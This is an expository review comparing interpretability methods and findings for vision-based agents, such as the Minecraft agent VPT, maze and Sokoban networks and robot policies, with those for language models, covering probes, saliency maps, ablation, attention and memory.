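# Interpretability findings from vision-based agents compared with those from language models

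## Two kinds of model and the tools used to look inside them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most of this research concerns language models, which take in and produce text. A smaller body of work applies the same tools to agents, which are networks that play video games, solve mazes or move robot arms, often using screen or camera images. Researchers ask similar questions about both, including how a network uses what happened earlier, whether its activations contain a description of its surroundings or of a goal, and whether it works out later steps before taking the next one. The answers are hard to compare because agents and language models differ in much more than the type of input they receive.

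### The agent loop

An agent runs in a cycle. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, such as a screen image. A network called the policy turns that observation, often together with earlier ones, into a probability for each available action. The program draws one action $a_t$ from those probabilities, the game or robot carries it out, and a new observation $o_{t+1}$ arrives. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) write the policy of their Minecraft agent as $\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, so an action may depend on present and past observations but not future ones. A full run of repeated cycles is called a rollout.

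A language model computes $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The two formulas have almost the same form, but the next input comes from a different source. The program running a language model appends the chosen token to the text and changes nothing else, whereas an agent's next image comes from its environment, and a small turn of the camera can change every pixel.

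This makes experiments on agents awkward. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, started the Minecraft agent VPT about 100 times in an identical scene with one villager to the left and one to the right. It went left about as often as right, but in several runs it passed both villagers, and once it turned round and walked away. Each rollout took about 15 minutes of processor time, and they estimated that testing one change to the network this way would need hundreds or thousands of rollouts. A researcher working on GPT-2, an early open language model, can change one word of a prompt and compare the two outputs in seconds. For their finer experiments, Jucys and colleagues recorded 300 frames, replayed them to the network and compared action probabilities. This makes the test repeatable, but the agent's actions no longer affect what it sees.

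Language models can have a loop too. When a model runs code or searches the web, it receives the result as new text, so its later input depends on its earlier actions.

### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, a network takes actions and receives numerical rewards, without labels for the correct action. Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. The maze network that appears throughout this literature received 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes.

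Imitation learning instead gives the network recorded behaviour to reproduce. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

which is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions in the recording. Put tokens in place of the actions and the preceding text in place of the observations, and this is the ordinary pretraining objective of a language model.

VPT was trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues first paid people to play Minecraft while software logged their keyboard and mouse input. From about 2,000 hours of this, a helper network learned to infer the player's actions from the frames before and after them, with 90.6% accuracy on key presses. The helper network then labelled some 70,000 hours of online video with actions, which VPT learned to imitate. The final objective in reinforcement learning was to obtain a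 diamond pickaxe.

Jucys and colleagues argue that agents are harder to explain than language models partly because agents are trained for long-term reward, while language models learn to predict the next token. This contrast is weaker now that developers also train language models by reward. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a small-scale counterpart of that practice, training transformers on closed-loop tasks with reward alone. The contrast is also weaker for VPT, which learned its basic skills by imitation.

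Robot policies combine the two kinds of model. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a model pretrained on images and text with an added output for movement. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes a VLA's observation as a camera image, the robot's sense of its own body position, and a written instruction. The output is a chunk of several consecutive actions. In π0.5, a widely studied VLA, the pretrained part is a vision-language model called PaliGemma. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into 50 movements. In OpenVLA-OFT, the language-model backbone feeds a small output network that predicts eight steps at a time, without a separate action expert.

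### The systems behind the evidence

Most findings on agents come from a handful of networks. One is the maze network from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). During its training, the cheese was always towards the upper right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later examined the network's internals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that researchers study on Sokoban. It is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next. Bush, Chung and colleagues examined its internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as did Taufeeque,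 Quirke and colleagues in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024).

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its external search program. A research post, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, covers a network that plays Craftax, a simplified 2D relative of Minecraft. The broadest work on robots is *Not All Features Are Created Equal* by Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), who ran more than 420,000 rollouts on five VLAs and one robot policy without language.

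| System | Input | Architecture and size | Training | Main study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (Minecraft) | Game screen, last 128 frames (6.4 seconds) | Convolutional network plus transformer, 250 million parameters | Imitation of video, then reinforcement learning | Jucys and colleagues |
| Procgen maze network | One 64×64 colour image from above | 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million | Reinforcement learning | Mini and colleagues |
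| Sokoban DRC, symbolic version | 8×8 board with 7 numbers per square | 3 recurrent convolutional layers, run 3 times per step | Reinforcement learning | Bush and colleagues |
| Sokoban DRC, pixel version | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per tile | Same design, 1.29 million | Reinforcement learning | Taufeeque and colleagues |
| Leela (chess) | Symbolic board, one map per type of piece and side | Transformer over 64 squares, 109 million | Imitation of an earlier model's search results | Jenner and colleagues |
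| Craftax agent | Symbolic description of the scene | Transformer over past observations, about 5 million | Reinforcement learning | *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* |
| Current VLAs | Camera images and instruction, often body position | Pretrained vision-language model plus action output, 450 million to 7 billion | Image and text pretraining, then robot demonstrations | Grant and colleagues |
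| Open language models (GPT-2, Llama 2) | Text tokens | Transformer that attends only to earlier tokens, about 100 million upwards | Next-token prediction, often followed by reinforcement learning | Many |

Leela, the Craftax agent and the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues receive symbolic boards, not camera images. Leela's input has a grid for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands. The publications on Craftax and on the symbolic Sokoban agent illustrate their results with colourful pictures that the networks never received, so it is easy to miss that the input is symbolic. Even the pixel version of Sokoban requires little visual processing. Each kind of tile has its own colour and fills one pixel, so there is no shape to recognise, whereas the original DRC agents received 8×8-pixel drawings. Of the agents in the table, only VPT, the maze network and the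 VLAs have to find objects in an image in the ordinary sense.

### What differs besides vision

VPT and GPT-2 differ in input, architecture, training objective and feedback from the world. Vision-based agents and language models often differ in size as well. A difference in findings could come from any of these factors.

Input matters partly because of how much of the situation it contains. A picture of a maze shows the whole present state, but a network that reads a list of chess moves has to reconstruct the board. Jenner and colleagues make this distinction between models trained on move sequences, which learn to track the board, and Leela, which receives the board as input. If researchers find tracking in the move-sequence models and none in Leela, the difference comes from what the input contains, not from vision.

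What a measurement means depends on the model's architecture. Transformers pass information between positions by attention, and an attention weight is the share that one position takes from another. In a language model, the positions are tokens in reading order. In VPT, they are frames in order of time, so attention to an earlier position is a form of memory. In Leela, they are the squares of one board, where attention runs in both directions and no square comes before another. The maze network has no attention and no memory of previous images. Its convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the picture, which keeps activations laid out like maps, called channels.

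The training objective affects which facts are useful to compute, and feedback affects what happens after an error. After a wrong turn, an agent may get a view that training never covered, or one that lets it correct the mistake. When a language model is scored on the next token of a fixed text, its errors don't change what it sees next.

Some comparisons hold some of these differences constant. The two Sokoban studies share an architecture and a training method but use different input formats, one symbols and the other pixels. Both found that editing activations that encode future box movements changes what the agent does. The input format made no visible difference to this result, though images with one pixel per tile are only a mild test. Leela is a transformer about as large as the smallest GPT-2, which makes the chess results more comparable to the language results than the subject suggests.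 The VLAs contain a language-trained network inside a robot policy.

### Reading activations

The simplest way to ask what a network has computed is to try to read it off. A linear probe takes a vector of activations $h$ and computes

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b,$$

a weighted sum plus a constant. Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on examples where they know the right answer, then test on new ones. If the fact has several possible values, each gets its own weights and the highest score wins. Bush and colleagues used probes with just 160 weights to read from each Sokoban square whether, and in which direction, a box would later leave it. A probe that small has little room to work out the answer by itself.

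Linear probes also work well on language models. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reviews a range of these successes and notes that they are largely descriptive and do not explain why a deep, nonlinear network should store facts in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Sometimes no probe is needed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found individual channels in the Sokoban network that directly represent upcoming movement in a given direction.

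High accuracy alone proves little, because the answer may already be plain in the input. A baseline probe, which is the same classifier trained on the raw observation, tests for this. In Sokoban, the probes on activations beat the baseline by a wide margin. In Craftax, probes for the agent's current goal scored high, but so did the baseline, because the scene and the inventory usually make the sensible next step obvious.

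The baseline, a weighted sum of the raw inputs, is stricter for a symbolic board than for a camera image. The board's inputs already identify the objects, whereas the image provides only brightness values, from which a weighted sum can hardly recognise a cup. A probe on a robot policy may therefore beat its baseline merely because the network has recognised the cup, which is not yet evidence of plans or goals.

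### Changing activations

Saliency maps show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. Unlike the remaining tools, they do not alter the network's computation.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and checking what changes. Jucys and colleagues tried both replacements on VPT and noticed no large difference between them. A crude ablation can be hard to interpret. When Grant and colleagues zeroed any single layer of X-VLA, one of their robot policies, it failed every task, and they treat such figures as upper bounds on how much a layer matters.

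Activation patching replaces activations with those from another run instead of deleting them:

$$h^{B} \leftarrow h^{A}.$$

Here $h^B$ comes from the run under study and $h^A$ from the same place in the network during the donor run. If the output changes, the patched place carried a difference between the runs that affects the output. What the test can show depends on the choice of donor. Jenner and colleagues altered a single square or piece on a chess board, and kept only alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. This focuses the test on what the stronger network computes and the weaker one does not. In language models, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) patches something narrower, the query vectors that determine which earlier tokens an attention component draws on. Grant and colleagues patch on a larger scale. They record activations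 from one robot episode, use them to overwrite the activations at every step of another, and see which path the arm takes.

A steering vector is a direction added to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Mini and colleagues obtained $v$ by running the maze network with and without cheese and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Researchers do the same with pairs of prompts in language models. The weights of a probe can also serve as $v$. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in Sokoban, adding only as much as it took to raise the probe's score to a chosen level.

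### Present is not the same as used

A probe can recover a fact from a network's activations even if that fact has no effect on the output. For example, an agent might face a door that is open ($d = 1$) or closed ($d = -1$), and red ($c = 1$) or blue ($c = -1$). Its network computes two activations, $h_1 = d + c$ and $h_2 = d - c$. The score for walking forward is $h_1 + h_2 = 2d$, so the colour cancels out. But a probe with weights 1 and −1 computes $h_1 - h_2 = 2c$, which always gives the correct colour.

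| Door | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Forward score | Colour probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, red | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 (red) |
| Open, blue | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 (blue) |
| Closed, red | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 (red) |
| Closed, blue | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 (blue) |

Adding the steering vector (−2, 2) to the activations for the open red door changes them to (0, 2). The probe now classifies the door as blue, but the forward score is still 2. Patching in the activations from the closed red door instead lowers the score to −2 without changing the colour. The output therefore depends on whether the door is open, not on its colour.

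Ablation could mislead here. Setting $h_1$ to zero at the open red door lowers the score from 2 to 0. Someone who knew only that $h_1$ helps reveal the colour might conclude that colour affects the score, when the ablation has damaged the information about whether the door is open.

Real networks show the same gap. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to predict which way the Sokoban agent would leave each square, and another to predict which way boxes would move. On the F1 scale, where 100 means no false alarms and no misses, the first scored 72.3 and the second 86.4. They then edited the activations to change each probe's prediction. The agent's behaviour changed to match in 7.1% of cases for its own direction and in 49.3% for the boxes, a far larger difference than the one in F1 scores. In the VLAs that Grant and colleagues tested, a probe identified the kind of prompt with over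 99% accuracy, even in models whose behaviour hardly depended on the prompt when the scene made the task clear. A model can also carry out a whole computation without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in Leela, learned preferences can override the result of looking ahead.

A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, though. Taufeeque and colleagues changed activations only at the square where the box, target or agent currently stood. The rest of the grid still held the old plan, so the network may have had contradictory information. Edits also tended to fail when they would have jammed a box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a jam, the success rate for boxes rose from 49.3% to 82.5%.

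## Saliency maps, attention maps and ablations: what a decision depends on

Researchers have often used saliency maps to explain what a game-playing agent is doing. Many of these explanations failed when other researchers tested them, and the reasons they failed also apply to attention maps and ablations.

### Saliency maps on Atari agents

Gradient saliency is the simplest kind. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for an action and $x_i$ is the brightness of one pixel, the saliency of that pixel is

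$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

the rate at which the score changes when the brightness changes very slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives this value for every pixel. The maps are often hard to read, however. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, attribute this to the kind of change that a gradient describes, which usually leads to an image the game could never produce.

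They blurred one small patch of the current frame instead:

$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I_t) \odot M_{ij}.$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the frame $I_t$, and the mask $M_{ij}$ is largest at position $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 around it. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In Pong, blurring the patch with the ball leaves the ball roughly where it was but makes its exact position uncertain. The saliency of the patch is the resulting change in the agent's logits $z$, the scores that a network converts into probabilities:

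$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I_1, \dots, I_t) - z(I_1, \dots, I'_t)\rVert^2.$$

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely action. For control agents, the hint pixels were random. The two kinds of agent appeared to play alike, but the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that could use them. Among 31 students, the share who correctly picked the control agent as the more robust player rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

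Most interpretations of saliency maps can't be checked against a known answer. In Pong, as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a bright patch on one part of the wall suggested that the agent was aiming to tunnel through it.

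Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 such claims from 11 papers. Forty of them explained an agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment. Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own in ToyBox, a version of Atari games in which researchers can move the objects. Moving an object, unlike blurring a patch of the image, produces an image the game could really show.

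In Breakout, an agent that aims at tunnels should respond to a tunnel wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Reflecting the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not restore the original pattern.

The other two hypotheses concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Viewers also had the impression that enemies became more salient as they came closer. The researchers found no substantial relationship between distance and saliency, either in 1,000 recorded frames or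 in experiments that moved the enemies.

Only the enemy pattern was an illusion. The Amidar map correctly showed a dependence on the score, since changing the score changed how well the agent played, but it did not show which changes would do harm. The Breakout map may also have been accurate for its frame, but it was a mistake to infer a general strategy of aiming at tunnels from sensitivity in one frame. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which then need to be tested with experiments.

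If a patch raises the logits of all actions equally, the formula gives a large $S$ even though the action probabilities stay the same. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes a related ambiguity in agents that estimate the value of each action. These agents' outputs combine how good the situation is with how good each action is, so a salient object may affect the agent's estimate of the situation without affecting its choice of action.

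### Object detectors in CoinRun and foliage in Minecraft

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used attribution to find parts of a network and then edited them. Their agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which it must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. It sees one 64×64 image at a time and has no memory. The network chooses actions and also estimates the agent's chance of success.

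They traced this estimate to the activations $a$ of a hidden layer, using a method called integrated gradients:

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha.$$

$F$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the estimate. The formula averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. The results add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, so they divide the whole change in the estimate among the activations.

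Grouping the results by channel revealed features that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The researchers then edited the next layer's weights to ignore the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures hardly changed. This result is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers could predict a specific kind of failure and then observe it. When they instead made buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edited network failed less often than that, so it must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

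The sign of an attribution can mislead too. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If seeing the end should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, a network could add 1 point for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The predictions would be nearly the same, but in the second case an attribution map would show the wall as unfavorable.

Feature visualization, a standard tool for image classifiers, failed almost completely on the CoinRun agent. The method starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly. It produces recognisable patterns with a classifier trained on varied photographs, but with this agent every layer after the first gave only featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues tried penalties on extreme colours, added noise and randomly generated artwork, but none helped. They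 suspect that the game requires little visual ability. A few pixels in a certain arrangement may be enough to identify a coin, and such a shortcut behaves unpredictably on images unlike the game's. Collecting real frames that strongly activated a feature worked better.

From this they propose that interpretable features tend to form when training is varied enough. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of unseen ones, and two researchers judged an average of 20% of their features interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. The judges could partly guess which agent they were looking at, and Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Results from VPT, the Minecraft agent, fit the hypothesis. Minecraft's scenery is much more varied than CoinRun's, and Jucys and colleagues' visualisations showed edges and colours in VPT's first convolutional layer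 and more complex textures in its fifth. If the hypothesis is right, the clouds of colour resulted from a lack of variety in the training images, and agents' networks need not be harder to visualise than classifiers.

Jucys and colleagues also made gradient saliency maps of VPT, both plain and averaged over noisy copies of each frame. Both kinds passed two standard sanity checks, which require a map to change when the network's weights are randomised and when the network is trained on randomised data. Some popular methods fail these checks because they mostly trace edges in the image. A map that passes depends on what the network learned, though a person can still misinterpret it.

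While VPT chopped a tree, the maps centred on the tree. When the tree was far away, they put more weight on the foliage than on the trunk. This suggests that VPT finds trees by their leaves, as do its attacks on a villager standing in place of a trunk. On the inventory screen, the maps highlighted a few item slots and the crafting area in a run where the inventory was empty, so a highlighted slot is not evidence that the agent has found something in it.

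### Whether attention explains an output

Language researchers had a similar argument about attention. A reader can easily colour each word of a text by its attention weight and treat the coloured words as the reason for a classifier's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that this is justified only if the weights agree with other measures of importance and different weights give different outputs.

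Neither held consistently in their recurrent classifiers. They compared how attention and gradients ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was only 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on baseball and hockey. For one negative review, the trained attention weights highlighted "waste", but the researchers found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

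Agreement on film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging. Agreement was probably lower in the recurrent network because it mixes information between positions before attention is applied. The weight on a position is then weak evidence about the word originally there. The same caution applies to later layers of a transformer, whether its positions hold words or, as in VPT, past frames.

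Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had imposed new attention weights on one text at a time, after training. No trained model had produced those weights, so they were not an equally good account of how a model works. An output can also have more than one valid explanation. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. With all attention weights equal, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

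Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and passed the original and alternative weights to a simple network that looked at each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights did carry information about which words mattered. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a position between the two. They found that attention was a noisy guide to importance, and that rankings based on gradients were often better at predicting the effect of changing the weights.

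This dispute has mostly ended. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that it largely concerned simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas transformers have many. Researchers still test attention by changing it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* does this by patching query vectors, and a second study from 2026 does it on models that see and act.

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on four tasks, including Sokoban and navigation in a simulated home. Success in Sokoban rose from 13% to 80%. The model also got better at answering separate questions about images, such as how many boxes a puzzle contains. Imitating expert runs did not improve these answers.

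Probes on the vision encoder, the part that first processes the image, kept about the same accuracy throughout training. Probes on the language-model layers became more accurate, rising from 48% to 64% at a middle layer in Sokoban. Attention shifted slightly towards the image. On a scale where 1 is the average attention per token, attention to image tokens rose from 0.340 to 0.358, and attention to text tokens fell from 2.698 to 2.660.

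To test whether attention matters, Zhang and colleagues took the untrained model and added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the later layers. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on a grid-world task, from 82.2% to 83.3% on reading cards and from 25.0% to 27.9% on Sokoban. Favouring text tokens instead lowered accuracy on all three. The direction is consistent, but the gains were only nine, two and four more correct answers, on test sets of 180, 180 and 140 images.

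The small size of the shift is a bigger problem for the explanation. A trained version of this constant raised attention to the Sokoban images from 0.411 to 0.632, about twelve times the rise the researchers report for reinforcement learning. Attending more to the image evidently can help this model answer questions. But it is still unclear whether the tiny shift during reinforcement learning accounts for much of the improvement, and the researchers did not test whether adding the constant helps the model complete the actual tasks.

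### What removing parts of VPT does

VPT has four attention layers, each with 16 attention heads that work in parallel. Each head outputs 128 numbers. For each frame in their 300-frame recording, Jucys and colleagues set these numbers to zero one at a time and measured how the probability of attacking changed, for a total of 4 × 16 × 128 = 8,192 ablations per frame.

The ablations had a noticeable effect only in frames where the agent was uncertain. When the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%, even the most effective of the 8,192 ablations had almost no effect.

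Part of this follows from the way networks turn scores into probabilities. For a choice between attacking and not attacking, the probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ is the log-odds, the difference between the two logits. Suppose that an ablation always lowers $z$ by exactly 1:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
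| 0.9999 | 0.9997 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | −0.231 | −0.62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00004 | −0.00006 | −1.0 |

The ablation changes the network's scores equally in each row, but the probability moves visibly only in the middle one. Jucys and colleagues considered this objection and repeated the analysis with log probabilities. They found an almost identical pattern and concluded that the scale was not the whole explanation. But log probability is just as insensitive near 100%, as the first row shows. The only difference they saw was some effect near 0% at the start of the episode, as expected from the last row. Their result establishes that ablating any single output doesn't change a confident action, but not how much each output contributes to that confidence. Comparing log-odds could show this.

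According to Jucys and colleagues, Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced each head's output with its average and found that head 0.9 made a significant difference to the logits for attacking versus not attacking. Head 0.9 also had the most influence of any first-layer head in the single-number ablations, in the frame that Jucys and colleagues show. But VPT completed its task just as well without it.

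### Self-repair in language models

Removing a component from a language model can also do surprisingly little damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how strongly each later layer's output supported the model's original answer.

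After an ablation, later layers partly made up for the loss. Often another attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before. Some late layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout had been an earlier explanation for how models learn to compensate in this way.

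Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the direct effect, the amount that the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and the correct token became more likely.

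Some of this self-repair is a side effect of rescaling. Before producing its output, a transformer divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the division enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair on average. They advise against setting a head to zero because that can change the overall size more than other replacements do. Their warning applies less to the VPT experiment, which zeroed one number at a time and got similar results using averages instead of zeros.

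VPT could still do the task without head 0.9, but the measurements suggest that this isn't another case of self-repair. Self-repair happens inside the network and reduces the change in the logits, and removing head 0.9 did change the logits. The likelier reasons lie after the network's output. Many of VPT's actions are so certain that a shift in the logits rarely changes them. And if VPT misses one blow at a tree, it can try again in the next frame, a twentieth of a second later, whereas a language model that has to predict one token gets no second attempt. To settle this, researchers would have to measure the head's direct effect and count how often its removal changes an action.

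The CoinRun agent's remaining ability to avoid buzzsaws is a closer parallel, because its backup was in the network. Hilton and colleagues did not establish whether the other detectors had been active all along or became stronger after the edit. It would be self-repair in the sense used for language models only if they became stronger.

### Why tests on agents are harder

Sampling makes individual runs unreliable. Jucys and colleagues gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. It chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second. In another test, it picked up the logs it needed for a crafting table, dropped them and went looking for trees. The researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see this behavior again.

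Language models also sample their output. With both kinds of model, researchers can avoid this randomness in a single decision by reading the probabilities directly or always taking the most likely option. For a whole task, they have to run the agent many times. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a behaviour that occurs in 30% of runs from one that occurs in 40% takes about 350 runs of each version. At VPT's 15 processor minutes per run, testing all 8,192 attention outputs this way would take about 720,000 processor hours.

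That limit comes from budgets and software, and it is already shrinking. Hilton and colleagues tested each edited CoinRun agent on 10,000 levels, and the robot study by Grant and colleagues was far larger. Varying a scene is also a practical problem. A Minecraft landscape is harder to edit than a prompt, but ToyBox lets researchers move a brick or an enemy as precisely as they might change a word. Scenes for physical robots are harder to control because nobody can restore a real kitchen to exactly the same state.

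An agent's actions affect what it sees next, which limits in principle what can be learned by changing its network. If a change alters just 1% of actions, a run of 300 steps has a 95% chance of containing at least one altered action. After that, the changed agent and the original may see different images, so comparing them frame by frame no longer isolates the effect of the change. Showing both agents the same recording avoids this problem, but the changed agent might never have reached the recorded scenes.

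Action probabilities and whole runs therefore measure different things. Jucys and colleagues let VPT attack only when it was at least 99% certain. It left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, which looked like a success. Then it got stuck trying to dig through the grass, because it was never certain enough to continue. Probabilities from a recording of tree-chopping would not have revealed this. Language models that run code or search the web could also fail during a run in ways that probabilities from a recording would not reveal.

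Ablation is also limited in principle, for both agents and language models, because the measured effect depends on what replaces the removed part, and no replacement is neutral in every case.

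## How each kind of model uses the past

A successful VPT run takes 3 to 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, but the model's attention reaches back only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. By the time the agent looks for iron, it can no longer attend to the frames in which it chopped its first tree. A language model usually has the whole text in its context window, so it can attend directly to a name from the first page.

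### VPT's six-second window

The screen may show most of the information VPT needs about its progress. If the row of items at the bottom contains a stone pickaxe but no iron pickaxe, the next step is to find iron ore. Jucys and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because VPT still works when items are in unusual slots or in parts of the inventory that appear only when the menu is open. To see which past frames the network uses, they plotted the attention weights of all 64 heads over the first 1,000 frames of an episode.

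Jucys and colleagues took the largest attention weight that any head gave each past frame. The last three or four frames always had high weights, as did a few older "key frames", which kept their high weights as they moved further into the past. One key frame came just after a block of dirt broke, and another just after the game announced that the player had made a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues speculate that the recent frames describe the immediate past and the key frames show which stage of the task the agent has reached. Taking the maximum may also exaggerate the importance of key frames, since a high weight from one of the 64 heads is enough to make a frame stand out.

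Many attention heads alternate between two modes. Head 2.2 (layer 2, head 2), for example, attends to particular older frames for a while and then mainly to the newest one. In the plotted episode, it switched to the newest frame when the agent looked up to chop the logs above it, but not when the agent looked down soon after. Head 0.9 attends to the previous frame, except when the inventory menu opens or closes. These patterns recur across episodes, but they are only correlations between attention and what is on the screen.

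### Four changes to VPT's input

Jucys and colleagues then fed the network the opening frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row. Head 1.2 still attended to every fourth frame, as it normally does, so the pattern doesn't depend on what the frames show. VPT was trained without frame skipping, so skipping can't explain the four-frame interval. The interval may come from the attacking arm's animation, which repeats every four frames, but nobody has tested this.

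The second test replaced frame 50 with a picture of the open inventory. Head 0.1 attended mainly to this frame for most of the time it was in the window. After the frame had left the window, the action probabilities still differed from the original ones, but only by around 0.1%. This is possible because each layer attends to stored activations, which the network computed from still earlier frames. With four layers, information could in principle reach the current frame from almost 4 × 128 frames earlier, or about 25 seconds, which is far less than the length of the task.

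The third test replaced 128 frames with plain red, starting at frame 150, which filled the whole window. When the normal images returned, the probability of attacking was back near 100% within a few frames, but the probabilities of camera movements took much longer to recover. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the agent, which was looking at a tree, may not have needed its memory to keep chopping, or that uncertain actions may be easier to disturb, as in their ablations. Another possibility is that misleading memories, rather than missing ones, affected the camera probabilities, since the red frames stayed in the window for another 6.4 seconds.

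Finally, the researchers reset VPT's memory at every step, so that it saw only the current frame. It barely reached a tree, chopped a single log with difficulty and never crafted anything. This is the strongest evidence that VPT needs its memory. But the reset removes the last few frames along with the key frames, and a network that can't compare two successive images has no direct way to detect movement. Losing that ability could be enough to ruin VPT's play. Deleting only the older frames would show whether the key frames matter.

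### Memory in recurrent foraging agents

A recurrent network has no fixed window. Its internal state at step $t$ is

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and anything it keeps from the past has to fit into $h_t$. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used reinforcement learning to train such networks on ForageWorld, a survival game based on Craftax. The agent sees only 9×11 squares of a 96×96 arena. Its food patches run out for a time, so it has to leave them and come back later.

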